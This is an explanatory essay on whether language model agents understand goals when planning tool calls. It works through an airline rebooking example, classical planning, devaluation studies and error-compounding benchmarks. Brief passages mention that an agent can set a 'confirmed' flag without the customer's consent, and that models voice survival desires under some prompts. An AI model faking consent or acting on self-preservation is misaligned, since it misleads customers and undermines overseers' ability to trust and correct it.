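# Do language model agents understand goals when they plan and sequence tool use?

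## What an agent does, and what understanding a goal could mean

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each step toward a goal stated in words. Such agents write software, search the web, and change or cancel bookings for customers. People who watch an agent work tend to describe it as they would a colleague, saying that it wanted a cheaper flight, saw that there was none, and changed its plan. Researchers disagree about how much of that description is literally true. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "understand" to mean different things.

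### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Training on a very large body of writing makes it good at predicting the next word, and further training makes it good at following instructions. On its own, it can explain how to change a booking but cannot make the change. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code around the model that lets the model act. It holds the instructions, tools and memory, and controls what runs when.

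The operator writes the instructions once, and the harness puts them in front of every conversation. *τ-bench* (2024) tests an agent that serves simulated airline customers. Its airline policy, which its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025) also uses, is a good public example of such instructions. The agent must list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. It may make only one tool call at a time, and it must refuse requests that break the policy.

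The model next receives a list of tools, which are functions that the harness can run, such as a database query. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, a tool's definition gives the model a name, a description and the arguments the function takes. The model does not see the tool's code. OpenAI therefore recommends an "intern test", which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only this description. In the version that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, the airline agent of τ²-Bench has fourteen tools, including separate tools for looking up a reservation, changing its flights and cancelling it.

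Now suppose a customer with booking K7Q2MD writes: "Please move my flight to Friday if that costs at most 100 dollars more. Otherwise cancel it and give me a refund." The 100 dollars cover everything extra, the difference in fare as well as any change fee. A sensible agent starts by looking up the booking, and the definition of the tool for that might read, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "name": "get_reservation_details",
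  "description": "Return the record of one booking.",
  "parameters": { "reservation_id": "string, such as 'K7Q2MD'" }
}
```

The model's output is then a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_reservation_details",
  "arguments": { "reservation_id": "K7Q2MD" }
}
```

At this point nothing has happened except that a model has produced a few more words. The harness reads the request, queries the airline's database and returns the result under the same call number. The fields here resemble those of a booking record in *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026):

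```json
{
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": {
    "reservation_id": "K7Q2MD",
    "route": "SFO to JFK",
    "date": "2026-12-09 (Wednesday)",
    "cabin": "economy",
    "status": "confirmed",
    "price_paid_usd": 310,
    "change_fee_usd": 25,
    "refundable": true
  }
}
```

An agent makes tool calls like this one in a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the updated conversation and the tools back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces something other than a tool call, usually a reply to the customer.

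It matters that the harness sends back the whole record because, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, a language model is a function without memory. Whatever it has not learned in training has to be in its input. Between calls, only the harness keeps a record of the customer and the 100 dollars. So when someone says that "the agent" kept its goal in mind for an hour, it is fair to ask how much of that was due to the model and how much to the harness's record.

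### State, goal condition and plan

A few terms from the older study of automated planning make it possible to say exactly what the customer is asking for.

The state is the set of facts true of the agent's environment at a given moment. Here it includes the booking, the seats left on Friday's flights and their prices. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out. For example, the agent can move the booking to a Friday flight only if that flight has a free seat. An action's effects are the changes it makes to the state. After a successful move, the customer has a seat on Friday and no longer has one on Wednesday.

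Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write a tool call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

where *d* is the tool, *u* its arguments and *s* the state before the call. The call yields feedback *f*, the text that goes back to the model, and a new state *s′*. For the lookup above, *s′* equals *s*, since reading a record changes nothing about the booking. For a cancellation the two differ, and the difference may be hard to undo. The notation also brings out that the model receives only *f*. It never sees the state itself, so anything that the feedback leaves out, such as a seat that another customer has just bought, the model has to infer or look up.

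The software enforces some preconditions by returning an error message when a call breaks them. Others appear only in a written policy, such as the requirement in τ²-Bench that the customer explicitly say yes. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) has a similar flight-change task, in which the tool that commits a change takes an argument called "confirmed". But the model fills in that argument, and it can write "true" whether or not the customer has agreed.

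A goal condition is a test on the state that tells whether the goal has been reached. For the flight request it has two branches:

- the customer holds a seat on a Friday flight, and the move cost at most 100 dollars in all; or
- no Friday flight was available at that price, the booking is cancelled, and the refund is on its way.

The second branch depends on the price of a Friday seat, which the agent cannot change. "Cancelled and refunded" is the right outcome if the cheapest Friday seat costs 140 dollars extra, but not if it costs 60. An agent that always cancels would therefore satisfy some customers even though the price had no effect on what it did.

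Test designers use goal conditions of this kind. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline task from τ²-Bench, counts a case as solved only if the reservations database ends in exactly the state that a reference list of correct actions produces and the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires. A separate language model judges whether the agent kept to the airline's policy, but that judgement doesn't affect the score, so the agent's route to the final state hardly counts.

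A plan is a sequence or graph of actions meant to lead from the current state to one that meets the goal condition. An agent may write out its plan before it acts, or it may just produce one tool call after another, in which case we have to find out whether it had a plan at all.

### Four meanings of "understands the goal"

Suppose the agent handles the request correctly. Someone who concludes that it understood what the customer wanted could mean any of four things.

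In the weakest sense, an agent understands a goal if it can restate it. When asked what the customer wants, it can answer that they want Friday for up to 100 dollars extra, and otherwise a refund. It may also recognize a paraphrase of the goal, or say whether an offer at 105 dollars would be acceptable.

In a more demanding sense, an agent understands a goal if it chooses actions for their consequences and chooses differently when circumstances change. If the cheap Friday seat sells out while the customer is deciding, the agent goes on to the refund. Researchers who study animal behaviour use a similar definition. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action counts as goal-directed when its performance is sensitive both to changes in the causal link between the action and its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. The definition doesn't specify what must happen inside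 the animal.

Other accounts do require something inside the agent. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* holds that an agent must display knowledge of what its actions bring about in the present context, and must also select them using goal representations, which are internally generated representations of the outcomes it desires. For the flight agent, something in the model's internal activity would have to represent "Friday, at most 100 dollars extra", and would also have to steer the calls.

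Understanding a goal could also mean intending to achieve it, which is probably what most people have in mind when they say that a travel agent understood them. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, starts from a definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states" and points out that the evidence on how people represent the outcomes of their actions doesn't explain the word "desired". An agent could represent Friday's flight without wanting the customer to be on it. Wanting is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intention. For *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, people described cases of acting intentionally. Desire for the outcome was central to their descriptions and the word "belief" rarely came up, although philosophers' models usually add beliefs about how to bring the outcome about.

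These four need not occur together. A model can recite a goal and then act on something else. It can also succeed while things unrelated to the goal affect its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably reached its targets in small grid worlds, but a key that served no purpose still influenced it.

Some of the four are easier to test than others. Restating the goal is trivial to test but proves little, because the goal's wording is already in the model's input. Sensitivity to consequences takes more work to test, but anyone who can run the agent can change its circumstances and watch what it does. To test for internal representations, a researcher needs access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: what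 a system does, what information its activations encode, and whether the system makes causal use of that information. They find that nearly all the evidence about agents, as opposed to bare language models, is still at the first level, but only the third would show that a representation guides what the system does. Intention is the hardest to test, because no experiment can settle whether an agent has it while people disagree about what wanting something requires.

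Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single behavioural test does not show whether a model has or lacks a capacity. A model that has the capacity may still fail because of the answer format, just as a child may fail because of how a question is worded.

### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before there were language models. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it expects food, which makes the action goal-directed, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing that has often been followed by food, which makes it a habit. The two can look identical from the outside. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that in people, too, the same action may come from either kind of control or from both at once.

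The standard way to separate acting for an outcome from acting out of habit is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the outcome worthless after training and watches whether the behaviour stops. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, investigators began using the test in the 1980s, most commonly by pairing the food with an injection that made the animal ill. If the animal then stopped working for the food, it had been acting for the outcome, and if it carried on, it had been acting out of habit.

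In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) taught 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access to one of the flavours. Free access to the flavour it had been working for made that drink less appealing, while free access to the other flavour controlled for the effect of being full. The mice then had ten minutes with the lever and no rewards, so that they could not learn anything new from the test. The mice trained for two days pressed much less when their flavour had been devalued than on the control day, while those trained for seven days pressed about as much on both days.

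Manusky and colleagues also changed the causal link between pressing and reward. They delivered the drink every 20 seconds without requiring a press, but made each press reset the timer, so that pressing delayed the reward. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and earned less. When the experimenters inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to habit, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again.

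The devaluation test is harder to interpret in people. Several attempts to show that longer training makes human volunteers insensitive to devaluation have failed, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that much of the apparent habit in such studies is a measurement artifact. Volunteers who had eaten their fill of a snack may still have wanted to earn some for later. The researchers tested 107 students using money instead of snacks, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Habit-like responding fell sharply, and what remained was more common among students who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. Similarly, if a language model agent keeps searching for Friday flights after the customer cancels the trip, one should first check whether the harness passed on the customer's message.

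Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how a devaluation experiment on such an agent could work. The experimenter would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards for responses to cues. The experimenter would then make the outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber expect the behaviour alone to reveal little. A simple task has many possible solutions, and a model's training text includes many descriptions of how habits work, so the model may reproduce the expected pattern from those. They put more trust in an intervention like the one on the mice, in which the experimenter silences whatever part of the network links the cue directly to the response. The experimenter would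 have to find such a part first, and the network may not have a separable one.

The flight request allows a rougher version of the test, in which the outcome is devalued halfway through by changing the facts and leaving the instructions alone. If the customer instead wrote that the trip was off and the booking should stay as it is, stopping would show only that the model follows the latest message. Suppose the second time the agent looks up the booking, the record shows that the airline has moved all Wednesday passengers to Friday free of charge. The goal condition already holds, so an agent that chooses its calls for their consequences has no reason left to change or cancel anything.

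## How planning a sequence of tool calls differs from making one call

A model can get a single tool call wrong by choosing the wrong tool or by giving the right tool the wrong arguments. To look up booking K7Q2MD, it has to call the lookup tool with exactly that booking number. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade a call at three levels: the function name, the argument names and types, and the exact argument values. Anyone with the correct call for comparison can check all three from the call alone.

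The flight request takes several calls, and the sequence can fail even if every call is well formed. The order of the calls matters, partly because some arguments are values that earlier calls returned. To search for Friday flights, for example, the agent needs the route, which is in the booking record. Earlier calls also change the state in which later ones run. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From State to Action* that a well-formed call can rest on stale information, such as a fare found before the customer took twenty minutes to reply. The right next call often depends on what the last one returned. The agent also has to decide when to stop, and it can get this wrong. In the formal model of Xu and colleagues, the agent can choose at each step to make any possible tool call or to take an action called Finish, which ends the run with an answer.

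Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that making correct calls and sequencing them are separate skills. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on travel bookings using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. One reward was for correct individual calls, and the other was for making all the required calls in a workable order. With only the reward for individual calls, the model made nearly all its calls correctly but lost the ability to coordinate several of them. With only the reward for order, it made the right calls in the right order but gave them arguments that failed. With both, its score, which counts the turns completed before the first failure, rose from 37.5% to 52.1%. The researchers trained and tested on the same 100 requests in that comparison. When they trained on other data and tested on 1,000 new requests, the best gain for this model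 was only two points.

### The flight request, step by step

Suppose the agent has four tools, which look up a booking, search for flights, change a flight and cancel a booking. The cheapest Friday seat costs 370 dollars. The customer paid 310, so the move costs 60 dollars in fare plus the 25-dollar change fee, 85 in all. A correct run could go like this:

| Step | Action | State afterwards | What the agent has learned | Goal met? |
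|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Wednesday seat held; a Friday seat is free | The customer's request | No |
| 1 | Look up the booking | Unchanged | Route, price paid, change fee | No |
| 2 | Search Friday flights | Unchanged | The move would cost 85 dollars | No |
| 3 | Describe the change and ask | Customer has agreed to it | The customer's yes | No |
| 4 | Change the flight | Friday seat held, Wednesday seat released | The change went through | Yes |
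| 5 | Finish | Unchanged | Nothing new | Yes |

Steps 1 and 2 don't change the airline's database, but without them the agent would have to guess the flight number and the price. If the cheapest seat cost 420 dollars, the move would cost 135 dollars, and from step 3 on the agent should instead ask about cancelling, cancel, and finish.

Now suppose the agent tells the customer right after the lookup that the booking is refundable and asks whether to cancel it. The customer takes this to mean that Friday was too expensive, and agrees.

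| Step | Action | State afterwards | Can the goal still be met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking | Wednesday seat held; a Friday seat is free | Yes |
| 2 | Ask about cancelling | Customer has agreed to cancel | Yes |
| 3 | Cancel the booking | No seat held; refund on its way | No |
| 4 | Search Friday flights | Unchanged | No |
| 5 | Change the flight | Unchanged; the tool returns an error | No |

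Every call in this run names a real tool and passes valid arguments, and the cancellation succeeds. But a Friday seat was available for 85 dollars, which rules out the refund branch of the goal condition. None of the four tools can restore a cancelled booking, so after step 3 the agent cannot satisfy the other branch either.

Whether the agent can recover from a mistake depends on which actions are still available. If it had a fifth tool for selling new tickets, it could book the 370-dollar seat after the refund, and the customer would save the change fee. But another customer could buy the seat between the two calls.

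*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces such errors to the way many agents choose their next step. They pick whichever step looks best in isolation, so they sometimes commit early to something they can't undo. Considering more candidate steps doesn't help if the agent scores them in the same short-sighted way. Looking just one step further ahead can help. In the flight case, it would be enough for the agent to check what it could still do once the booking was gone.

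### The classical formulation

Planning researchers have had an exact way of stating such problems since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed a planner called STRIPS. A planning problem in this style has four parts:

- a set of objects, here the booking, the flights and the customer;
- an initial state *s*₀, which is the set of facts true at the start;
- a set of actions, where each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts it makes true, add(*a*), and facts it makes false, del(*a*);
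- a goal condition *G*.

The agent can carry out an action in state *s* only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). The new state is then

*s′* = (*s* without del(*a*)) together with add(*a*)

A sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the previous action left behind, and *G* holds in the final state *s*ₙ. The two tools that alter the booking look like this:

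```
change_flight
  preconditions: booking is active; Friday seat is free;
                 customer has agreed to the change
  makes true:    customer holds Friday seat
  makes false:   customer holds Wednesday seat

cancel_booking
  preconditions: booking is active; customer has agreed to cancel
  makes true:    booking is cancelled; refund is on its way
  makes false:   booking is active; customer holds Wednesday seat
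```

Writing the problem this way makes the dead end easy to prove. Changing the flight requires an active booking. Cancelling makes "booking is active" false, and none of the four tools makes it true again. So no sequence that begins by cancelling, however long, can put the customer on a Friday flight.

Classical planning assumes that the planner has a complete description of the initial state and that each action has exactly its listed effects. The flight agent doesn't have Friday's price until it searches, so no fixed sequence written beforehand would suit both a 370-dollar seat and a 420-dollar one. It needs a plan that branches on the price, or it has to act, check the result and plan again.

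*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile networks, where an agent assigns an internet address to a phone. If the network refuses to authorize the phone, the correct procedure ends after one call. If an authorized phone already has a permanent address, the procedure takes three calls. If it doesn't, the agent has to request a new address before it can record the assignment.

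### Which calls depend on which

Not every pair of calls has a required order. A directed graph records only the orderings that matter. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, draw an arrow from one tool to another if the second can legally follow the first, which typically means that it needs the first tool's output or a precondition that the first tool establishes. For the flight request, leaving out the customer's consent, the graph is:

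```
                  route                flight number
look up booking ---------> search ----------------------> change flight
                             |
                             |   price over the limit
                             +--------------------------> cancel booking
```

If neither of two calls depends on the other, even indirectly, their order doesn't matter. An agent with two bookings to look up could start with either, or look up both at once if the airline's policy allowed it.

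Cheng and colleagues use such a graph to score order. They match each required call *i* to the position μ(*i*) of the first call in the agent's run that uses the same function, and compute

*R* = (1/|*V*|) · Σᵢ [*i* has a match] · Πⱼ [μ(*j*) < μ(*i*)]

where *V* is the set of required calls, *j* runs over the calls that *i* depends on, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. A call earns credit only if everything it depends on came earlier. One missing prerequisite reduces its credit to zero.

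Unlike the other two arrows, the arrow from the search to the cancellation doesn't come from the tools' requirements. Cancelling takes only a booking number, which the customer gave in the first message. The search has to come first because this customer wanted a refund only if Friday was too expensive. It wouldn't be needed for a customer who had just written "cancel my booking". In Gao and colleagues' graphs, the arrows depend only on the tools and are the same for every request, so a sequence can be allowed by the graph but wrong for the person who asked. An agent could learn from thousands of bookings that a search comes before a change, without taking into account what the customer wants. Searching before cancelling is better evidence that the goal affects the order, at least if the same agent cancels immediately for customers who set no condition.

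In a sequence of tool calls, some arguments come from the results of earlier calls. In one car rental request from Cheng and colleagues' data, the customer names a hotel in San Diego. The agent looks up the hotel's coordinates, passes them to a search for cars, and passes the vehicle number from that search to a tool that returns the package price. When Qwen3-8B had chosen the right function, it got arguments from earlier results wrong 7.9% of the time, and arguments from the customer's own words wrong 14.7% of the time. Copying a vehicle number was easier than turning "Halloween, 10 AM" into a date and a time. These error rates probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only calls that it made, and many runs stopped before reaching the later calls, which depend most on earlier results.

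### Wrong order, premature stops and duplicates

Garigipati and colleagues sort failed runs by comparing the agent's calls with the correct procedure. Besides wrong tools and runs with no calls at all, they distinguish three kinds of sequencing error:

- **Wrong order:** the run contains all the required calls, but in a different sequence. An agent that asks for the customer's consent only after it has changed the flight makes an error of this type.
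- **Premature stop:** the calls are correct and in order as far as they go, but the run ends too early. The agent finds the 85-dollar option, tells the customer about it and never makes the change.
- **Duplicate call:** the agent repeats a valid call without getting any further, for instance by running the same flight search three times.

By these definitions, cancelling first is a wrong-tool error, because the correct procedure includes no cancellation when a Friday seat costs 85 dollars extra.

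Garigipati and colleagues tested four models on a short address task that took three calls, and none made a wrong-order error. They then gave the three stronger models procedures of 5 to 50 calls, with 100 tools to choose from and 30 runs at each length. Two were already failing often at 20 calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which its makers built for tool use, stayed nearly perfect up to 30 calls but got much worse by 50. In most failures at these lengths, the model stopped too early. The long procedures involved little planning, however. Every tool took the name of a region and returned one measurement, so no call needed another's result, and the order mattered only for scoring. The test mainly measured whether a model could work through a long list without stopping early. Runs also often ended early in Cheng and colleagues' data, most commonly right after a call with a wrong argument.

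The harm a duplicate call does depends on what the call does. Searching twice wastes a second, while paying a refund twice loses money. Duplicates can happen when a tool makes a change but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports two benchmarks of such cases. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated a write that was still under way, or whose request had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request so that the server ignores repeats. In LIMBO, it cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. An agent without a key can check whether the first call took effect before trying again.

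### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, the probability that it gets ten steps in a row right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For twenty steps, it is about 0.36.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run drops to *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is

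*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, an agent has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row when that probability is 0.95, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would be hard to notice on single calls, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

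The arithmetic assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that one error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and there is evidence against each.

Errors seem to come in clusters. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 episodes and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. For most of the models, the initial drop was steeper than independent errors would produce. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, in which a call that departed from the usual path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would too. That comparison held the model and the task fixed. Many others don't, so the clusters they find may appear simply because hard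 tasks produce many errors.

Agents also recover from errors, which the formula rules out. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs, mostly with mouse and keyboard. Language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they corrected every error, but only 18.0% of those on which they corrected some, about the same as the 20.6% of those on which they corrected none.

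Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model, with numbers chosen for illustration, to show how much recovery could matter. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about six in ten do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that no theory yet predicts how quickly a real agent's reliability falls as tasks get longer.

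### Scoring a step after a correct history and after the model's own

When an agent fails at step six, the cause may be step six itself or a mistake at step two. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* by scoring each step twice, once after a history in which every earlier call was correct and once after the history the model had produced itself.

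Their tasks were artificial. Each tool took a number and returned another, which it computed with constants that the model never saw. Whether the number was odd or even determined which tool to call next, so choosing the wrong tool sent the rest of the run off course. For llama-3.1-8b, the average success rates per step were:

| Steps in the task | After a correct history | After the model's own history | Share lost |
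|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

The last column is one minus the ratio of the two rates. In six-step tasks, the model's own earlier mistakes reduced its success rate by 69%. Longer histories had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate after a correct history from 0.700 to 0.572.

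These results come from a small 2024 model tested on 65 six-step tasks. The only other model with a comparable amount of data, allam-2-7b, lost a similar share, but it tended to apply the odd-or-even rule backwards and so was hardly doing the task. Larger models made too few errors on these easy tasks to show whether they cope better with their own mistakes. Qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps, and llama-3.3-70b lost 19% at six steps, measured on twelve tasks.

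The 69% figure also depends heavily on the scoring. Noorain and colleagues counted a call as correct only if its arguments matched a fixed reference run. After one wrong tool, the model has a different number from the one in the reference, and it can't get back to the reference value because the constants are hidden from it. None of the 869 steps that followed an error counted as correct. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have produced the same data as one that never did. The scoring rule therefore builds in the assumption that the model can't recover. Under that assumption, a constant success rate of 0.572 per step would give an average of about 0.21 over six steps, not far above the measured 0.179.

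So the researchers rescored the same outputs, giving credit for a call that continued correctly from the number the model actually had. Under this scoring, an earlier error reduced the rate of correct steps by 15% for llama-3.1-8b and 32% for allam-2-7b, compared with 100% under exact matching. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%. This suggests that the models mostly kept applying the rule as well as before, but to the wrong number.

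A drawback of the new rule is that a run can score well and still end with the wrong result. Suppose the flight agent misreads the change fee as 75 dollars. It calculates that the move would cost 135 dollars, asks about a refund and cancels. Every step after the misreading is sensible given what the agent had recorded, but the customer still loses an affordable Friday seat. A low score for the later steps would suggest that the agent had lost track of the goal, when it had only misread a number.

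### Making a plan and carrying one out

A failed run may also have started from a good plan. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. To test execution alone, they gave models the plan, so the models had nothing to decide. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

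Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The success rate on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so this decline can't be due to earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

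The researchers suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes, since a model that has learned to predict the next word would be likely to continue a record full of errors with another error. To test this, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The models did worse at turn 100 as that share rose, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to those answers.

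Reasoning also lets a model do more in one turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, but with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is far simpler than most of what agents do. Sinha and colleagues note that a real task may have several correct plans, so a model that departs from the plan it was given isn't necessarily making a mistake.

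Later work suggests the same. *LEAD* (2026) attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors that compound during execution, even when the plan is trivial or available to the model, and argues that a model can execute a long task stably only if the task is split into parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. MAKER treats each move as a separate task and uses votes to catch errors. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per step stayed about the same, and MAKER completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

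The success or failure of a long run doesn't by itself show whether the flight agent can plan. If its operator has written "look up, search, ask, then change or cancel" into the instructions, a flawless run shows that the model can follow a procedure, but the operator may have done all the planning. If the agent works out that order itself and then mistypes the flight number, it has planned correctly even though the run fails.

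## The case that agents understand the goals they plan for

Some philosophers hold that an agent like the one in the flight example literally has goals, and others hold that we have good reason to think it does. Interpretationists base their argument on how the agent behaves. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever base theirs on what people notice when they talk to a model, and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini base theirs on how some programs store an agent's goals as text.

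Two changes to the flight request help distinguish these arguments. In both, the agent has found a Friday seat that would cost the customer an extra $85 and is waiting for a reply.

- **New fare:** the price of the seat rises from 370 to 420 dollars, so the move now costs 135 dollars.
- **New rule:** the fare rises in the same way, and the airline also stops paying refunds for cancelled bookings.

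With the new fare, the customer's instructions call for a refund, but under the new rule the agent can no longer deliver either outcome the customer asked for. Canceling anyway would leave the customer without a seat or the money, so the agent should go back and ask the customer what to do.

### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

We can often predict a chess program's moves without knowing anything about its code. We assume that it wants to win, work out which move would help, and expect it to make that move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. We could in principle predict the same moves from the physics of the computer or the program's design, but that would take far more work.

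Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into an account of what beliefs and desires are. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that even very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

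**Main premise:** to have a goal is to behave in ways that are best explained and predicted by attributing that goal.

If that is right, whether the flight agent has a goal depends only on how it behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, for an interpretationist, an agent's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. An agent that offers the Friday seat at 85 dollars and books it after the customer agrees seems to want what the customer asked for and to believe that the move costs 85 dollars.

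Because we attribute beliefs and desires together, a critic might worry that the interpretationist can explain anything. Suppose the fare rises and the agent books the seat for 135 dollars. It may not care about the limit, or it may still believe the old price. With a person we might have to guess which, but the harness records everything the model received. Once a search result showing 420 dollars has come back, the interpretation specifically predicts that the agent will stop the change and offer a refund. Once the agent has also read that refunds have ended, it should not cancel without asking.

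Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence comes from coding agents. These agents break a large objective into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when something fails. They often write a plan as a list and then follow it. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan.

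Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a responder can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. One version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. This is weaker evidence, since the earlier round was still in the model's input and could have changed its offer in many ways unrelated to a plan. Models' statements about themselves are weaker evidence still. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post that applies Dennett's idea to language models, points to desires about survival that models express under certain prompts. But people write a great deal about wanting to survive, and a model could produce such sentences without acting on them.

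Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do have internal representations of the world, but that it remains open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They give several reasons for hesitating:

- The user's prompt sets the agent's goal.
- Agents typically start each session without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training, the operator's instructions and the user's requests all shape what an agent does, and there may be no clear order of priority among them.
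- A slight change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot.

The source of the goal seems the least troubling of these. A human travel agent also gets the goal from the customer, and nobody concludes that the travel agent lacks the goal. Having no memory of last week's bookings also matters little to whether an agent understands the current one.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat, and it does challenge the main premise. If "otherwise cancel it" and "if not, call the whole thing off" led the agent to do different things, the wording would predict its behaviour better than the goal would. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found something like this in games where a model divides money. Most models preferred equal splits, but changing how the prompt framed the game, for example by hiding its social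 context, reliably moved them toward maximizing payoffs. However, hiding the social context changes more than the wording, and people might also share less if they didn't know another person was involved. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports coherent preferences in every model it tested, though it elicited them by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, not by watching them pursue anything.

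One reply to the instability worry is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a model playing chess today tries to win even though it has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. David Chalmers proposes something similar in his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether it has a genuine mind.

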